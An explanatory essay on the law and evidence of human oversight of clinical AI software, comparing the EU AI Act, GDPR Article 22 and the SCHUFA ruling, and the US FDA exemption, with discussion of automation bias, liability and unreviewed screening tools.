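The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). It delayed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for the uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

Software already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic program in early 2028 and use it unchanged for years without Article 14 applying. The Omnibus also softened a related duty, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but, according to Legal 500, don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

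The AI Act's high-risk rules may be narrowed for medical devices before they take effect. The Commission can now limit requirements that duplicate device law. According to Taylor Wessing, it also proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Whether Article 14 would remain much as it is for these devices depends on the final text.

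One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Providers who follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "effectively overseen" means in practice. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) promised the key standards by the end of 2026. By 21 October 2026 the Official Journal listed only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps updated.

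The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's table of contents is more promising than the bare wording of Article 14, with clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overloaded overseers and on testing for automation bias. It also lists retrospective review as a kind of oversight, alongside continuous monitoring and intervention after an alert. But the clauses on keeping reviewers independent and blocking unreviewed outputs fall under biometric identification, so a hospital that wanted those protections would have to adopt them voluntarily.

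### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes the decision necessary or a law authorises it. The conditions are tighter for automated decisions that rely on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest.

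Having an employee click "accept" does not get around the rule, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber and found that the human review behind some drivers' dismissals was little more than symbolic.

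The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a person's likelihood of repaying debts and passed the score to a lender, which refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain much, because the lender might not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could have said it hadn't made the decision.

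The same gap can exist between a software company that produces a score and a hospital that uses it. If doctors nearly always withhold a treatment when the score is high, the score itself may count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. But that ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, while a hospital often runs the software itself, with the vendor acting on its instructions. A doctor also has professional duties to the patient that a bank clerk doesn't have. No Court of Justice ruling seems to have settled how far SCHUFA applies to clinical advice.

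### The clinician who could have checked

In the United States, the doctor's role can exempt software from device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must support a health professional with recommendations, use medical information and not analyse images or signals from medical equipment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

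FDA guidance revised in January 2026 explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software should set out, in plain language, the information it used, how it reached its recommendation and how well its developers validated it. It should also alert the doctor to missing or unusual data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the doctor would have too little time to review any of this.

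The revision also loosened one part of the 2022 guidance. Software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options had generally fallen outside the exemption. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from inventing poor alternatives to fill a list. But someone has to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

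If software qualifies for the exemption, nobody at the FDA examines the evidence for it before sale. The doctor in effect does part of the regulator's job, on the assumption that she could check each recommendation. European law is nearly the opposite, since software that informs treatment stays high-risk however carefully the doctor reviews it.

This exemption doesn't cover software that renews prescriptions without a physician, because no professional reviews its advice. The FDA may still choose not to regulate such software. It didn't plan to intervene in Utah's trial, and it seems to have published no general policy on autonomous prescribing. Federal law still requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for these drugs. A bill introduced in the House in January 2025 would let AI count as a practitioner if a state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the software.

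### Twenty seconds under each test

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about stomach pain. Software reads her record and recommends against sending her to a specialist. The doctor accepts the recommendation after 20 seconds, enough time to read about 80 words at an ordinary speed.

| Law | What an investigator would examine | What the 20 seconds would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design: explanations, warnings, ways to override or stop the system | Very little, if the doctor could have refused |
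| GDPR, Article 22 | The software's actual influence on the decision | A reason to look at how she handles other cases |
| US exemption | The possibility of review: whether the software shows its basis to a doctor with time to check it | Very little, unless developers designed it for decisions this quick |

An investigator could apply the first and third tests without meeting the doctor. A well-designed program would pass both on the day it went on sale, however hastily she later used it. Under Article 26, an investigator could at least ask whether the hospital had given her enough support, but would have to argue about what "enough" means. The reasons the FDA wants software to display would also be hard to fit into 80 words. If she read only the recommendation, being able to review its basis did not help the patient.

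The GDPR test comes closest to addressing whether the human has control, but it is the hardest to apply. One quick acceptance is weak evidence that a doctor simply deferred to the software, because the doctor may have already examined the patient for 15 minutes and made a decision. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove deference either, since good software and a careful doctor will usually agree.

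A hospital could measure the software's influence directly by showing doctors the same invented records with opposite recommendations and comparing their answers. If 90% refused a referral when the software recommended refusing and 20% refused when it recommended referring, the advice would have shifted the refusal rate by 70 percentage points. A court might well call that drawing strongly on the software, but probably wouldn't if the figures were 55% and 45%.

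The woman may never bring a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, because she may not be told that an automated system was involved. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but that list leaves out most medical devices. The GDPR gives her a right to information about automated decisions, but the hospital may believe that its doctor made the decision and that it has nothing to disclose. If she wins under Article 22, one of her main rights is to have a person review the case, but that person may also have only 20 seconds to do it.

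### Rules that assume a reviewer who doesn't exist

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government software in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. He argued that the policies wrongly assumed people could do the oversight required of them. The evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't, because they struggled to judge the quality of the software's advice and often overrode it in the wrong cases.

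Green's second, more troubling argument is that these policies make things worse by giving a flawed system legitimacy. Because a person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, officials can buy software they would otherwise have rejected, and the vendor can blame that person when she misses one.

The residual error formula shows how this could happen in a hospital. If a program is wrong in 10% of cases and its buyers assume that doctors will catch 95% of the errors, they expect wrong decisions in 0.5% of cases. The oversight rule then makes the purchase look safe, and they may approve it, although the rule has not improved the software or the doctors. If the doctors catch only 60% of the errors, roughly the rate in the first Lahore trial, the true figure is 4%, eight times as high.

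Green's argument applies only partly to medicine. He was writing about government, where an official may have little more than a file and a score. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, and even the misled doctors in Lahore caught many errors, so his claim that people can't do the job is too broad for clinical work. But his point about false reassurance still holds whenever buyers assume a detection rate that nobody has measured.

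In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II suggest another reason why such rules disappoint. They argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person is for. That person might correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, treat the patient with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. These roles call for different arrangements. Correcting errors takes time and independent information, while taking responsibility in the most minimal sense requires only a named, licensed person. Treating the patient with dignity may mean listening to her, even if nothing she says changes the diagnosis.

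They also warn that a person and a machine together don't necessarily combine the strengths of both. A hurried doctor using a poor program may combine their weaknesses instead. Article 14 at least states that oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The physician named on Utah's renewals seems to be there mainly to take responsibility, and the state partly concedes this by promising not to discipline her.

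### The person closest to the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A person blamed in this way protects the technology's reputation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station as an example. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them. A doctor who approves a dose based on a faulty record is in a similar position, because the display shows nothing wrong and her name is on the order.

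In an experiment on blame in medicine, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (*NEJM AI*, 2025). When no software was involved, 56% sided with the patient. That share was 50% when software had also missed the bleed and 73% when software had found it.

If real juries behave similarly, a radiologist who overrules a correct warning takes a large legal risk, while one who misses something the software also missed is slightly safer than if she had worked alone. A radiologist's lawyer would probably advise her to follow the software when in doubt. Fear of blame can therefore strengthen the automation bias that her review is meant to counteract.

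### Evidence, institutions and shared blame

Green proposes institutional oversight rather than taking people out of the loop. An agency must justify using the software at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public then reviews the case and must approve it before the agency starts. The demand for evidence transfers easily to private hospitals. They have no obvious equivalent of the public review, although a medical board or a patients' council might take it on.

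Before buying a program, a hospital could plant 200 errors among test cases and give ten of them to each of 20 doctors. If the doctors caught 60% overall, the hospital would know the group's detection rate to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the doctors differed a lot. It could then compare the remaining error rate with that of its existing practice. Ten errors are too few to judge any one doctor, so the hospital would need to repeat the test regularly, as laboratories do with people who read Pap smears.

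The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias might eventually require something similar. But Article 14 binds the provider, who could run the test on rested volunteers in a quiet room. A hospital would learn more by testing its own staff at the end of a shift. If the results are bad, it should be prepared to hire more reviewers, narrow what the software may do or drop it, because otherwise the test would only give managers more evidence for blaming the reviewer.

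Liability can push companies in the same direction if it falls on them as well as on the doctor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If defective software injures a patient, a doctor's contributing mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. That is a fairly direct answer to Elish. The patient still has to establish a defect, and a program with a disclosed error rate of 5% may not be defective just because it erred in her case. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

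Sharing liability shouldn't excuse careless doctors. If the hospital gave a doctor enough time, a full record and real freedom to refuse, and she still accepted absurd advice, it is fair to hold her responsible. If it gave her only 20 seconds, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace.

### When there is nobody to review

A rule that requires human review depends on a qualified person being available. Where clinicians are scarce, the patient may wait months for a signature or never get one, and counts of the software's errors don't include the resulting harm.

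Suppose 1,000 people need an assessment, the software is right 95% of the time, and the only clinician can properly review 200 cases, catching 60% of the errors in them. Under mandatory review, 196 people get the right answer, four get a wrong one and 800 get nothing. Without review, 950 get the right answer and 50 get a wrong one, an increase of 754 right answers and 46 wrong ones. Dropping the review would be worthwhile unless one wrong answer did more than about 16 times as much harm as one right answer did good. A wrong answer probably wouldn't do that much harm for a screening test that a nurse can repeat, but it easily might for a drug that can kill.

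Having the clinician review the 200 cases that the software rated least certain would be better than either of these. If 30 of the 50 errors were among them, she would catch 18, leaving 32, and everyone would get an answer.

Regulators have already allowed software to operate without a clinician's review in some cases like this. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting them. In its main trial, which enrolled 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Its maker has said that it, rather than the doctor, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses.

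A later American trial, ACCESS (2024), tested the effect of automated eye examinations on access in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated examination during a visit to the diabetes clinic had it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Part of the gain came from examining patients during the visit, and a camera with a human reader elsewhere might have achieved some of that too, if a reader was available.

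In 2021, the World Health Organization similarly recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over, although it rated the certainty of the evidence as low. People whose X-ray looks suspicious normally go on to a laboratory test, so false alarms get an independent check, but nobody checks the people whom the software clears.

European law may leave more room for this than the objection implies. Article 14 requires oversight that fits the risk, and the draft standard includes retrospective review and a clause for cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible. A clinic couldn't use that clause just because it is short of doctors, since a shortage isn't a technical obstacle. Some American state laws offer a partial model because they require a doctor only when an insurer refuses care, which lets software approve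 care by itself. In screening, however, the all-clear often needs more protection because it ends the search for an illness.

Poor regions may get unreviewed software because it is cheap, while richer ones keep their doctors. Patients in poor regions may also differ from those in the original trials. For example, more of them may have old lung scars from tuberculosis, which can resemble active disease. Programmes therefore need to test the software locally and adjust the score at which it flags an X-ray. To find the cases it misses, they must give a laboratory test to some people whose X-rays it classified as normal. If one in 500 of those people had tuberculosis, 2,000 tests would find about four cases. That is expensive for a poor clinic, but a national programme could do it once for many clinics and repeat it whenever the software changed.
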